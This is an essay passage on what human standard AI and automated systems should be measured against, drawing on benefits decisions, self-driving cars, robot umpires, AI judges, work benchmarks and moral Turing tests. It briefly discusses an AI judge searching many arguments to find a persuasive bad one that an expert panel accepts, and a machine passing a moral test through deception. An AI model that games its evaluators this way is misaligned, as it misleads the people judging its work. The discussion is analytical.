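A more serious objection is that an average doesn't show who bears the errors. Suppose 100 of the office's 1,000 monthly applicants are self-employed, and the examiners get 7% of decisions wrong in each group, which makes 70 errors. The program makes 24 errors among the self-employed and 36 among the others, or 60 in all. Its overall error rate is lower, so it passes Volokh's test, but a self-employed applicant is now more than three times as likely as before to get a wrong decision. To limit such increases, the office can keep the average as its main comparator and add a condition that no group's error rate may rise by more than a stated amount.

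### The average driver and the careful driver

Volokh mentions self-driving cars as a case where matching ordinary drivers is enough. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a different standard. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the vehicles.

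In the Department for Transport's draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposes to set the standard at careful and competent driving, and no higher. The consultation on the draft was to close on 9 September 2026, according to a note by the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026). The government expects to complete the full legal framework by late 2027, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026) of a letter to a parliamentary committee.

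The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging human driving. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or competent but careless. Suppose careful drivers cover 95% of the miles in a town and have one injury crash per million miles, while impaired or distracted drivers cover the other 5% and crash ten times as often. The town's average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 injury crashes per million miles. A self-driving car with 1.3 would crash about 10% less often than the average but 30% more often than a careful driver.

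Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that such a car should be on the road. They modelled American road deaths under a policy of allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, and compared it with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long run, the early policy saved more lives in every scenario they considered, and hundreds of thousands more in some. The early cars save lives during the years when the stricter policy would keep them off the road, and they can still improve later. The conclusion depends on early deployment not slowing that improvement, which a few shocking crashes could do by turning the public against the technology.

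The policy also requires a way to tell when the cars are 10% safer. The recent death rate on American roads is about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven. A trial would have to cover roughly 60 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 10% reduction in that rate. Regulators would instead have to rely on simulations or on more common events, such as injuries, and assume that deaths follow the same pattern.

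Another objection is that the effect on safety depends on which drivers the cars replace. If the car in the example replaced all the town's drivers equally, crashes would fall by a tenth, but if it mostly replaced sober taxi drivers, crashes would rise. A careful driver who switched to the car would also take on extra risk, even if average safety improved. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021) that people tend to believe they drive more safely than average, and that this belief helps explain why they demand such safe self-driving cars.

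The British standard avoids this problem but is hard to measure. The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. Pilot schemes will be too small to show statistically whether a vehicle has met such a target, local crash records are unreliable in places, and crash statistics arrive too late for the decision to authorise a vehicle. The draft instead has ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as responding to hazards and adapting to the weather. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver more concretely, as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

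The department reasons that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will together be as safe as those drivers. This inference is weaker for machines than for people. An examiner who watches a person drive well for 40 minutes can assume that the person would also stop at a flooded road, because nearly everyone who can drive that well would know to stop. A program may lack abilities that no examiner would think to test. One principle in the draft does guard against the problem with averages, though, by requiring that vehicles not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users.

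### Choosing the benchmark for Waymo

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the longest public record to compare with human driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than that benchmark. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which reviews earlier comparisons, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

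Waymo has kept the figures up to date with the same methods. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82% fewer with any injury. There were 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These figures count every crash a Waymo car was in, whoever was at fault.

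Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, including drunk drivers. It says this answers the most basic question about a new vehicle technology: how it changes the status quo. That is a good reason for the choice, and it corresponds to the second aim of the British Act. Waymo adds that these results are not meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough", a question it addresses through a separate internal process before releasing software.

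Even when the standard is the average driver, the comparison depends heavily on the area. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A car with 2.5 injury crashes per million miles would have 63% fewer than the average driver in San Francisco but 28% more than the average driver in Phoenix. Waymo therefore adjusts its benchmarks to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data it uses is annual. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues try to fill this gap with a new source of mileage data.

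The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction in its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads involving all the companies' automated vehicles. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample there was small.

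A stricter standard would be people who drive the newest cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that used both benchmarks. It reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. By these figures, the newest cars have about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than cars in general. A self-driving car that only matched the newest cars would therefore look safer than the average car without driving any better than a person in a new one.

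Data are missing on the human drivers most relevant to replacement. A driverless taxi replaces a taxi or ride-hailing driver, but Waymo says there are no public data on how often such drivers crash per mile across a wide range of outcomes. The company has tested its software's ability to avoid collisions against a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. It can't turn the results into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo would fall short of a careful driver only if careful drivers had injury crashes at less than 18% of the average rate. That would be surprising, since careless drivers crash into careful ones too, but no data exist to rule it out.

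When a driverless taxi replaces a bus journey, comparing it with human-driven cars does not show whether the passenger is safer. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, objects that human drivers are too low a standard, and cites the transport researcher Todd Litman's figure that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers.

Automated vehicles with a low crash rate can also fail in ways that any competent driver would avoid. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the American safety regulator had documented several cases of automated vehicles driving into active emergency scenes. Waymo recalled thousands of cars in May 2026 because they might drive onto flooded roads, and nearly 3,900 in June because they might enter a closed motorway construction zone and keep driving.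 Such events are too rare to change the average crash rate much. The British principles on weather, roadworks and emergency services address them directly, so a regulator has good reason to test behaviour as well as compare crash rates.

### The strike zone in the rulebook and in practice

Baseball has had to choose between the written rule and the way people apply it. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passes through the strike zone and a ball if it doesn't. Hasday (2025) reports in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* that human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong. Automated ball-tracking systems are accurate to within fractions of an inch, and even their opponents accept that they are more accurate than umpires. Major League Baseball already uses such a system to grade its umpires.

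Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone as a three-dimensional space over the plate, from just below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the uniform pants. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through any part of this space. But umpires usually call a ball when the pitch only clips the bottom of the zone at the front or the top at the back. Players and fans expect those calls too, so a machine that followed the rulebook called strikes on pitches that looked like balls to them.

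The league changed the machine's three-dimensional strike zone to a flat one in Triple-A, the highest minor league, contrary to the written rule. It kept a flat zone when it approved an automated system for the major leagues starting in the 2026 season. That zone stands over the middle of the plate, with its top at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%. The rulebook also defines the top and bottom differently.

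This choice affects what counts as an error. Some pitches clip the front edge of the rulebook zone but miss a flat zone. An umpire who always calls them balls is wrong under the rulebook but right under the flat zone. Some of the errors in a figure like the 8% may therefore come from the difference between the two definitions, while others are misjudgements of a pitch travelling at over 90 miles an hour.

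Umpires also depart from the rule in ways nobody has written down. They favour pitchers with a reputation for accuracy, and some people think they should enlarge the zone to speed up lopsided games. Hasday replies that a league could program any of these preferences, even calling 60% of pitches at the corners strikes and the rest balls. He takes more seriously the objection that a league may privately want a bigger zone in lopsided games but be unwilling to say so. And if the league chooses a bad zone, the mistake affects every game, not just the games one umpire works.

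For the major leagues, the league chose a compromise in which human umpires still call every pitch, but teams can challenge a call, and the machine's call on a challenged pitch is final. Each team gets two challenges a game and keeps any that succeed, so players have a reason to save them for clear mistakes. In a spring trial in 2025, players won about 52% of their challenges. That rate doesn't measure the umpires' overall accuracy, because players only challenge calls they believe are wrong.

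The benefits office faces the same choice over late documents. If it measures the program against the regulations, the program will end a grace period that applicants have relied on. If it measures the program against what the examiners do, it has to write an unofficial practice into the program, where a court or a journalist could find it. The office could also ask for a change in the regulations, which would remove the conflict for both the program and the examiners.

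### Scoring a judge by the decisions of a higher court

Hasday wants to know whether an AI judge could show that it is more accurate than human judges. He gives a condition under which everyone should accept that it is. Out of every 100 cases, let A be the number with a clear answer and B the number without one. Let C be the share of clear cases that humans get wrong and D the share that the machine gets wrong. The condition is

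A × (C − D) > B

If there are 95 clear pitches and 5 unclear ones, and umpires misjudge 8% of the clear ones while the machine misjudges none, then A × (C − D) is 95 × (0.08 − 0) = 7.6. This is more than the 5 unclear pitches, so the machine makes fewer mistakes even if it misjudges all 5 and the umpires judge them all correctly.

The benefits office would probably not meet this condition. Of every 100 applications, 90 are simple, and examiners get 4% of those wrong. Even a program that made no mistakes on the simple applications would get only 3.6 more right than the examiners do, while the other 10 applications are hard. The condition is even harder to meet in court, because clear cases seldom reach a judge.

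Without such a consensus, people have to agree on the aim of the decisions and on a way to measure it, which is difficult, as bail hearings show. Hasday cites a study estimating that an algorithm could reduce crime by at least 14.4% while jailing the same share of defendants as human judges. Critics reply that the researchers counted arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol, and that bail decisions should also aim to eradicate racial disparities.

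Volokh proposes a measure that would work for all kinds of legal decisions, in which an expert panel judges how persuasive each judge's written opinions are. Hasday objects that an opinion can be persuasive and wrong. He imagines a father who pushes a baby stroller through a park that bans vehicles. A brilliant argument for fining the father might convince a reader that the case is close, though she still thinks he should go free. A single sentence in his favour would not move her at all, though she agrees with it. This objection works if persuasion means how far an opinion shifts the reader, but Volokh mostly means whether the reader ends up accepting the result, and in that sense the brilliant argument failed to persuade her. Hasday also objects that people often disagree about who the experts are, which is harder to answer.

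Hasday proposes that human and AI judges at the same level decide randomly assigned cases, and that the office running the courts count how often higher judges agree with each group. The legal system already treats the higher court's decision as correct. His main example is the American immigration system, where 23 appeal judges review the decisions of about 650 immigration judges. In one year, one federal court reversed the appeal judges in whole or in part in 40% of its cases. He would promote some of the 23 to a new reviewing court, put AI judges in the vacant posts, and have the new court review a random sample of decisions from both groups. Some human judges would always stay at the lower level so the comparison could continue.

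With this comparator, an AI judge that is better than its human colleagues can score higher than they do, which is an advantage over the annotator tests, which compare a program with its peers. The random sample also includes decisions that nobody appealed, so it would catch wrongful refusals that a count of successful appeals misses. The benefits office could do the same by sending 200 randomly chosen decisions a year to the tribunal, half of them made by the program.

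The weakness of this method is that a higher court has more authority but not always better judgement, so a program that predicted the senior judges' mistakes would score better than one that avoided them. As in Volokh's test, the reviewing judges should not know which decisions came from a machine, because they may treat those decisions differently. The method doesn't suit decisions that depend on watching a witness, since the reviewing judges only see the written record.

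### One deliverable or a whole project

Two tests of AI on paid work show how much the result depends on what the human standard covers. OpenAI published one of them, GDPval, in 2025. Professionals in 44 occupations, averaging 14 years in their field, wrote tasks based on their own work and produced the documents, spreadsheets or slides each task called for. Other experts from the same occupation then compared an AI model's version with the professional's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, graders rated the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 38.8%. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

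The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety also published in 2025, uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, such as animations, architectural plans and video games. Evaluators compare the AI's finished project with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would have accepted the AI's version. In the first results, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%.

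GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in well over a third of comparisons on one test, but did acceptable work on fewer than one in fifty projects on the other. The gap between these two scores still needs explaining, even though models have improved a great deal since.

Part of the explanation is that the tasks differed. GDPval tasks took the professionals about seven hours on average and mostly produced office documents. The freelance projects averaged about 29 hours and often needed video, sound or 3D models, which the AI systems of 2025 handled badly. Many of the systems' failed projects were incomplete or contained files that didn't open.

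The unit of success also differs between a single deliverable and a whole project. Suppose a project consists of four deliverables, and a model has a 38.8% chance of matching a professional on each, independently of the others. It would match the professional on all four only about 2.3% of the time. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but a client who commissions an animation can't use one good scene if the rest is missing.

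Blind preference is also a relative measure. If both versions of a report have faults, a grader still has to choose one or call it a tie, so the AI can get credit for a bad report that is slightly better than the human's. Acceptance by a client is closer to a fixed threshold. On the other hand, a GDPval score below 50% may understate a model's usefulness, because GDPval compares the model with a veteran, and a company might otherwise have given the work to a trainee.

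At the benefits office, a test like GDPval would have experts compare individual refusal letters. A test like the Remote Labor Index would have them check a whole claim from first contact to payment, which is what the office needs if the program will handle the claim alone. Neither benchmark includes clients who change their minds halfway through, though examiners deal with this every week.

### Whether machines should do better than people

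Some people think a machine should have to do better than any of these human standards. Several respondents to the British government's call for evidence thought "careful and competent" was unambitious for vehicles that never get tired or drunk. The Department for Transport replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that requiring one would delay vehicles that are expected to save lives. Kalra and Groves used a model to quantify the effect of such a delay. If a program already makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, delaying its approval leads to more mistakes.

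A related reply is that the demand is a double standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argued that people who demand detailed explanations from algorithms often overestimate how well humans can explain their own decisions. A judge explains her decision by what she believed and intended, and nobody asks what happened in her brain. They argued that a similar kind of explanation should generally be enough from a machine.

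Günther and Kasirzadeh argued in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that some situations call for a double standard, with more transparency required from algorithms than from people. Both sides can accept that a double standard needs a reason, but they disagree about whether machines differ from people in ways that justify one.

For error rates, one such difference is that a program repeats its mistakes. In the earlier example of partly shared errors, each examiner wrongly refused 10% of qualified applicants, but only about 5% were refused three times in a row. A program that gives the same answer every time could therefore wrongly refuse at most 5% without leaving applicants worse off. It needs half an examiner's error rate on a single decision to meet the same standard, which is the applicant's chance of eventually getting the money.

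Public distrust is a weaker reason for demanding more. The department cites a survey suggesting that a standard above "careful and competent" could considerably increase public support. People don't benefit from a safe vehicle they won't use, so a regulator might reasonably allow some delay to gain wider acceptance. But the benefits office's applicants have no choice about using the program, and a family wrongly refused by a tired examiner isn't helped by a 99% standard that applies only to the program.

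The office's inexperience with the program is a better reason for a stricter standard. The office has watched its examiners handle floods, factory closures and changes in the law, but it knows the program only from one trial. At first it could require a larger advantage over the examiners, or let the program decide only a tenth of the applications, and then relax the requirement as the program's record grows. It would also have to keep some examiners working on a random share of the applications, or it would soon have no current human performance to compare with the program's.

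## Whether matching outputs is enough when reasons matter

Every test and comparator so far measures what a performer produces, such as a decision, a report or a crash rate. Some critics think these measures are incomplete when a program makes decisions about people, because a refusal should be based on a reason as well as being correct.

### The argument from output

Volokh makes the fullest case for judging a program by its output alone. His argument has three steps:

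1. What people need from someone in a role is the role's output.
2. Experts who don't know who produced the work find the program's output at least as good as that of the average person who would otherwise do the job.
3. The program is therefore an adequate substitute for that person.

Judging by outputs alone is easy to accept for medical diagnosis, since a patient wants the right diagnosis and doesn't much care how the doctor reached it. Volokh applies the same standard to judges, whose work depends on reasons more than almost anyone else's.

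Whether the first step holds for judges depends on what counts as output. Volokh thinks an AI judge's output would have to include a published opinion justifying each ruling, even on the minor questions that busy human judges often decide in one line. People trust a human judge partly because of her character and her oath. A program has neither, so trust in it would have to rest on its written justifications.

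Volokh deliberately doesn't require an AI judge to explain why it reached its result, only to give reasons that support it. The output therefore includes written reasons, but not whatever actually produced the ruling. Stretching "output" to mean "a ruling made for legal reasons" would make the first step indisputable, but the second step would fail because no panel could tell from reading opinions whether a ruling was made for legal reasons.

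Since the panel in the second step judges how persuasive the opinions are, Volokh imagines a program that drafts the best opinion it can for each possible result, predicts how likely each is to persuade the panel, and adopts the one with the highest chance. If its best opinion for granting a claim has a 60% chance and its best opinion for refusing has a 75% chance, it refuses. Judging by persuasiveness lets each evaluator apply her own idea of a correct ruling. If the evaluators also value compassion, they can ask which opinions are most compassionate. Volokh thinks people need compassionate judgments, and that a program might supply them even if it can't be a compassionate judge.

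A persuasive opinion can rest on a false fact. A benefits office's refusal letter might argue convincingly from a payslip that belongs to somebody else, and a panel shown only the letter would miss the error. Volokh accepts that fact-finding needs a different test. In that test, the program and human judges assess recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence emerged later.

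A program that searches for persuasive arguments will also find persuasive bad ones. Suppose an experienced panel accepts a bad argument only once in 100 times. If the program drafts 200 arguments for the wrong result, and the panel's reactions to them are independent, there is an 87% chance that the panel would accept at least one. A program that predicts the panel well would submit that one. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation, and that the most anyone can ask of an opinion is that such people accept its reasoning. But the panel in this example is already experienced, and a human lawyer can't search through 200 arguments in an afternoon.

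The third step assumes that the program's future work will resemble its work in the test. Volokh compares this to promoting a junior lawyer to partner, when the firm stops checking each brief and relies on one overall evaluation. This is riskier with a program, for the same reason that a driving test is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Volokh himself warns that an AI judge might come to rely on irrelevant words that happened to correlate with success in past cases, and that litigants who found out could add those words to their submissions.

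### Two judges with the same record

Suppose two judges hear appeals from the benefits office. The regulations let them excuse a late document if the applicant had a good reason. Judge Avery asks whether the applicant could reasonably have sent the document on time. Judge Blake, who may be a person or a program, looks for words like "hospital", "funeral" and "flood" in the appeal letter, and then writes an opinion in Avery's style. In all 2,000 appeals so far, applicants with good reasons have used those words and the others haven't, so the two judges have made identical rulings.

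Then someone appeals because a gas leak kept her out of her flat for a week. Avery excuses her and Blake doesn't. The next applicant was on holiday with a friend who works at a hospital, and Blake excuses him.

The 2,000 matching rulings are strong evidence about further appeals of the same kind. If the judges disagreed on even 0.15% of such appeals, they would have had only a 5% chance of matching every time. But as with the program that refused applicants from three streets, the record is weak evidence about cases unlike the past ones. The tribunal could test such cases by rewriting old appeals, first rewording them without changing the facts, then changing the facts but otherwise keeping the original wording. If the judges disagree on 2% of the rewritten appeals, a set of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. Volokh suggests a similar check for prejudice,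 in which testers give an AI judge the same case twice and change only a witness's race or sex.

The method can also show whether a stated reason had any effect on the decision. If a program's refusal letter cites savings above the limit, the office can lower the savings to below the limit in a copy of the file and run the program again. If the program still refuses the claim, and no other ground for refusal exists, the stated reason didn't determine the result.

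Now suppose Blake's patterns are so rich that the two judges agree on every rewritten appeal, respond identically to every change in the law, and write the same opinions word for word. Volokh similarly contrasts Judge Hal, which applies legal rules, with Judge Robby, which might generate millions of opinions and screen them against precedents. He would choose whichever persuades the panel more often, even if that is Robby. Anyone who would still rather appear before Avery needs an objection that doesn't depend on how the judges behave.

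### Objections that better testing could answer

Many objections to automated decisions are predictions that a program will eventually decide differently from a good human. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) start from the idea that decision-makers owe people due consideration. A judge who decides on bail by flipping a coin wrongs the defendant, even if she is open about it. The paper then describes several ways that relying on an opaque program can fail the people it decides about.

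In one hypothetical example, a program labels a defendant as dangerous because of his long criminal record. It can't take into account his neurologist's testimony that a brain tumour caused his past behaviour and that surgeons have removed it. In a real case, a tool for screening job applications learned to favour people called Jared. Another, at Amazon, learned to mark down applications that contained the word "women's".

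A tribunal could find all of these faults, and Blake's, with suitable test cases. But some faults are too rare for testing to be practical. Grant and colleagues imagine a program that rates everyone named Aloysius as extremely likely to reoffend. If one applicant in 100,000 has that name, a trial of 1,000 applications has only about a 1% chance of including one. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend models whose rules people can read, which often predict about as accurately as opaque ones.

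Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that no list of rules can capture good moral judgement, so a machine that follows a list can't reproduce it. Grant and colleagues reply that modern systems infer their rules from examples and can learn strategies too subtle for anyone to write down. But they leave open whether a system with readable rules could ever match an adult's moral reasoning. If it couldn't, the models that are easiest to inspect would be the least suitable for decisions that need moral judgement.

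This objection still implies a difference in behaviour. If a machine lacks moral judgement, it should eventually make worse decisions than people who have it, and hard cases chosen by experienced examiners could reveal this.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues were writing about armed robots, for which the roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed a standard much like Volokh's. According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, Arkin requires only that a robot perform better than the average human soldier, not that it be morally perfect. His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 study from the Iraq War by the US Army's medical command. It found that American troops admitted to war crimes, failed to report others they had seen, and often didn't know what counted as a war crime. A robot that merely followed the laws of war could therefore be an improvement.

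Purves and colleagues' second objection would apply even to a robot that met this standard. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of a certain ethnic group, and who kills only legitimate targets. His conduct matches that of a good soldier, yet most people think there is something wrong with it. They also ask whether a state should deploy soldiers who can't be moved by moral reasons. A robot, like those soldiers, may do the right thing but can't do it for moral reasons.

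They regard this as a strong reason against such weapons, but one that a large enough improvement in conduct could outweigh. They also accept its odd implication that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the smarter mine chooses whom to kill. They think the smarter mine might still be morally better overall.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) replies that this objection favours human soldiers only if we imagine ideal ones, since real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. It argues that a robot, which can't act for right or wrong reasons, is preferable to soldiers who will probably act well but might not. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* also disputes the objection, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) points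 out that the objection relies on metaphysical and ethical assumptions that not everyone shares.

The same distinction applies in the benefits office. Suppose one examiner correctly refuses a claim because the applicant's savings are too high, and another correctly refuses it because she dislikes his accent. The second examiner has wronged him, even though he gets the same letter. A program without any dislikes doesn't wrong him in that way, but it also doesn't decide for a good reason, as the first examiner did. So whether the objection favors people over the program depends on how often the office's actual examiners decide for good reasons.

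### Whether a ruling rests on its reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes the corresponding argument about judges, but his concern is what makes a ruling legally valid rather than a judge's motives. He imagines a Martian so good at physics that it can predict every word of a human judge's ruling from the positions of particles. A second creature, the syntax monster, can make the same predictions from patterns in earlier texts. In his scenario, people appoint these creatures as judges.

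Suppose one of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only answer that the particles were arranged in such a way that a human judge would have printed this order, and the monster can only give the same kind of answer about characters on a page. Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away, because neither answer is even an attempt to show that he owes the money. He argues that AI systems which work from correlations in data can't offer a better kind of answer, however accurate they become.

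Afrouzi accepts that such a system could write an opinion identical to a human judge's, but he says its reasons would be a justification added afterwards. Onlookers could also write reasons for a ruling issued without any, and the ruling would still not have been based on them. He doesn't object to prediction in other jobs. He says the system could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because her forecasts rest on correlations anyway.

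His standard for judges is deliberately low. A judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule still meets it, because a rule is the kind of thing that could justify a ruling. He would extend the standard to some decisions outside the courts, such as loan decisions, so it plausibly covers benefits claims too.

Afrouzi argues that the basis of a ruling matters even if the results never differ, because many cases have no right result until someone decides them. Suppose the regulations don't say whether a cancelled bus excuses a late document. If Avery weighs the arguments and decides that it does, people can accept the question as settled because they can defend how she reached her answer. Blake reaches the same answer by matching words, which nobody could defend as a way to settle an open question.

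Volokh replies that human judges often can't fully explain their decisions either. They may believe a witness without being able to say exactly why, then offer an explanation they hope will persuade. Afrouzi answers that if this were true in general, it would discredit human judges without making machines acceptable. He also thinks the reply confuses the workings of a judge's brain cells, which involve no legal rules, with her conscious reasoning, through which she follows those rules.

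That answer leaves him open to an objection. If brain cells that know nothing about law don't prevent a judge from following a rule, it isn't obvious why a program that learned from correlations can't follow one. Grant and colleagues say that a system implements a rule when it is disposed to behave in ways that can be accurately explained by its applying the rule. By that definition, Blake might be applying the good-reason rule in the version of the case where nothing distinguishes the two judges. Afrouzi would reject this, because he holds that human reasoning, unlike a program's processing, can't be reduced to the physical processes beneath it. He says he assumes nothing about how brains work, but his argument seems to depend heavily on this assumption.

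He regards juries as the hardest case for his view, since a jury gives no reasons and its members may have had different ones. One of his suggestions is to require legal reasons only for questions of law, which would let a program take a juror's place in deciding facts. Another is to limit the argument to trials without juries. He is criticising systems that work from correlations, so in the benefits office his objection seems not to apply to a simple program that refuses claims because a programmer wrote in the savings limit. It does apply to a more accurate program that learned from past decisions.

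### What the person decided about is owed

Grant and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't depend on whether programs can follow rules. They imagine that scientists can build a perfect model of any juror. Lawyers question potential jurors and choose a jury as usual, but the jurors then go home while their models hear the case. Each model considers the same evidence as its juror would, applies the same rules and reaches the same verdict.

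This case is stronger than the one with Avery and Blake, because even the rules are the same. Grant and colleagues still think the defendant would have a complaint. When jurors weigh his claims carefully, they take responsibility for the verdict on behalf of the public and show him respect as a fellow citizen. If the jurors are at home, nobody does either of these things. The argument applies to every automated system that lacks a moral agent's capacities, even one whose workings anyone can read.

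They don't think this duty settles the question, since a program's advantages could outweigh it. It also isn't clear which decisions the duty covers. They mention criminal verdicts, decisions to kill in war, and medical decisions for an unconscious partner. A decision on a benefits claim is less serious than most of these, though it can determine whether a family has an income.

Grant and colleagues say the applicant is owed individual consideration by a person. Someone could reply that citizens can take responsibility collectively, by choosing the program through their representatives and making a named official answer for it. That would give the applicant someone to blame and perhaps to sue, but no one would have considered her individually.

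Another reply is that careful consideration takes time, and people suffer while they wait. Volokh expects AI judges to make the legal system affordable for people who can't now use it. Afrouzi answers that courts are slow because governments underfund them, so AI judges and long delays aren't the only options. This is a fair point to make to a legislature, but the manager of a benefits office can't raise her own budget and may have to choose between AI and long delays.

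Governments have begun to treat human consideration as a right. *The right to human decision* lists the European Union, the United States, China and the African Union among those that have endorsed such a right in some form. Under their guidelines, people with final authority should be able to review important algorithmic decisions, such as those on housing loans.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) examines the possible grounds for such a right and points out that no jurisdiction has defined precisely what it involves. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he found each justification inadequate and suggested that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. His suggestion comes close to making Volokh's first premise a legal right. It would satisfy an applicant who mainly wants the correct result,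 but not one who believes she has a claim to a person's attention.

People can also have a right to a human decision and still get little human consideration. *Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have an AI tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits. The aim is to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews each draft and signs it if she agrees. If she disagrees, she has to revise it, and the state agency investigates the discrepancy. This extra work gives a busy referee a reason to sign.

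Grant and colleagues say that a person who defers to a program without further thought adds no consideration. If the benefits office followed the Nevada plan, a referee would spend five minutes on each file, and the 1,000 monthly applications would take about 83 hours instead of 3,000. In five minutes she might catch an obvious mistake, but she could hardly weigh the applicant's circumstances. An office that accepts a duty to consider each applicant has to allow time for it, and the program would then save much less time.

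### The moral Turing test

If nobody can see whether a program has moral reasons, one option is to test how well it handles moral questions. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described the moral Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in a conversation about right and wrong.

They saw two problems with this test. First, it rewards skill at talking about morality rather than good behaviour. An interrogator could instead compare descriptions of what the person and the machine did, with identifying details removed. Second, even with this change, the interrogator might recognise the machine because it consistently behaves better than a person.

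To deal with this, Allen and colleagues proposed a comparative version in which the interrogator says which of the two is less moral. The machine passes if the interrogator doesn't choose it more often than the human. They worried that this might set the standard too low, since people often behave badly and designers should perhaps aim higher. A machine could also pass overall while sometimes acting much worse than the person would. They suggested a stricter version in which the machine must not come out worse in any single comparison.

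Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz rejected the whole approach in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), arguing that a machine can pass a test built on imitation through deception or poor reasoning, and that such a test can accept a machine that behaves worse than it could. For instance, a benefits program that discovers a mistake might be able to find, within a minute, every earlier applicant the mistake affected. No human examiner could do that, so a test of whether the program resembles an examiner wouldn't require it.

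Arnold and Scheutz wanted verification instead. Designers would build systems whose reasoning people can inspect, and would show that this reasoning reliably predicts how the system will act. Verification would expose Blake's word list even if it had never produced a wrong ruling. But the standard is hard to meet for systems that learn from data, because their designers often can't say what rules the systems have learned.

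Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a version of the test in *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They showed a representative sample of 299 American adults pairs of written moral evaluations, one by a person and one by the language model GPT-4. The participants first rated the quality of each evaluation without knowing that a computer had written any of them, and they rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. The researchers then told them that a computer had written one evaluation in each pair and asked them to identify it. The participants picked the right one significantly more often than chance.

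GPT-4 therefore passed something like the comparative test and failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised GPT-4's answers partly because they were better than the human ones. Readers who prefer the machine's answer in 75 out of 100 pairs can identify it 75 times by guessing that the machine wrote the answer they prefer. Interrogators could similarly have identified GPT-4.5 by reversing their verdicts.

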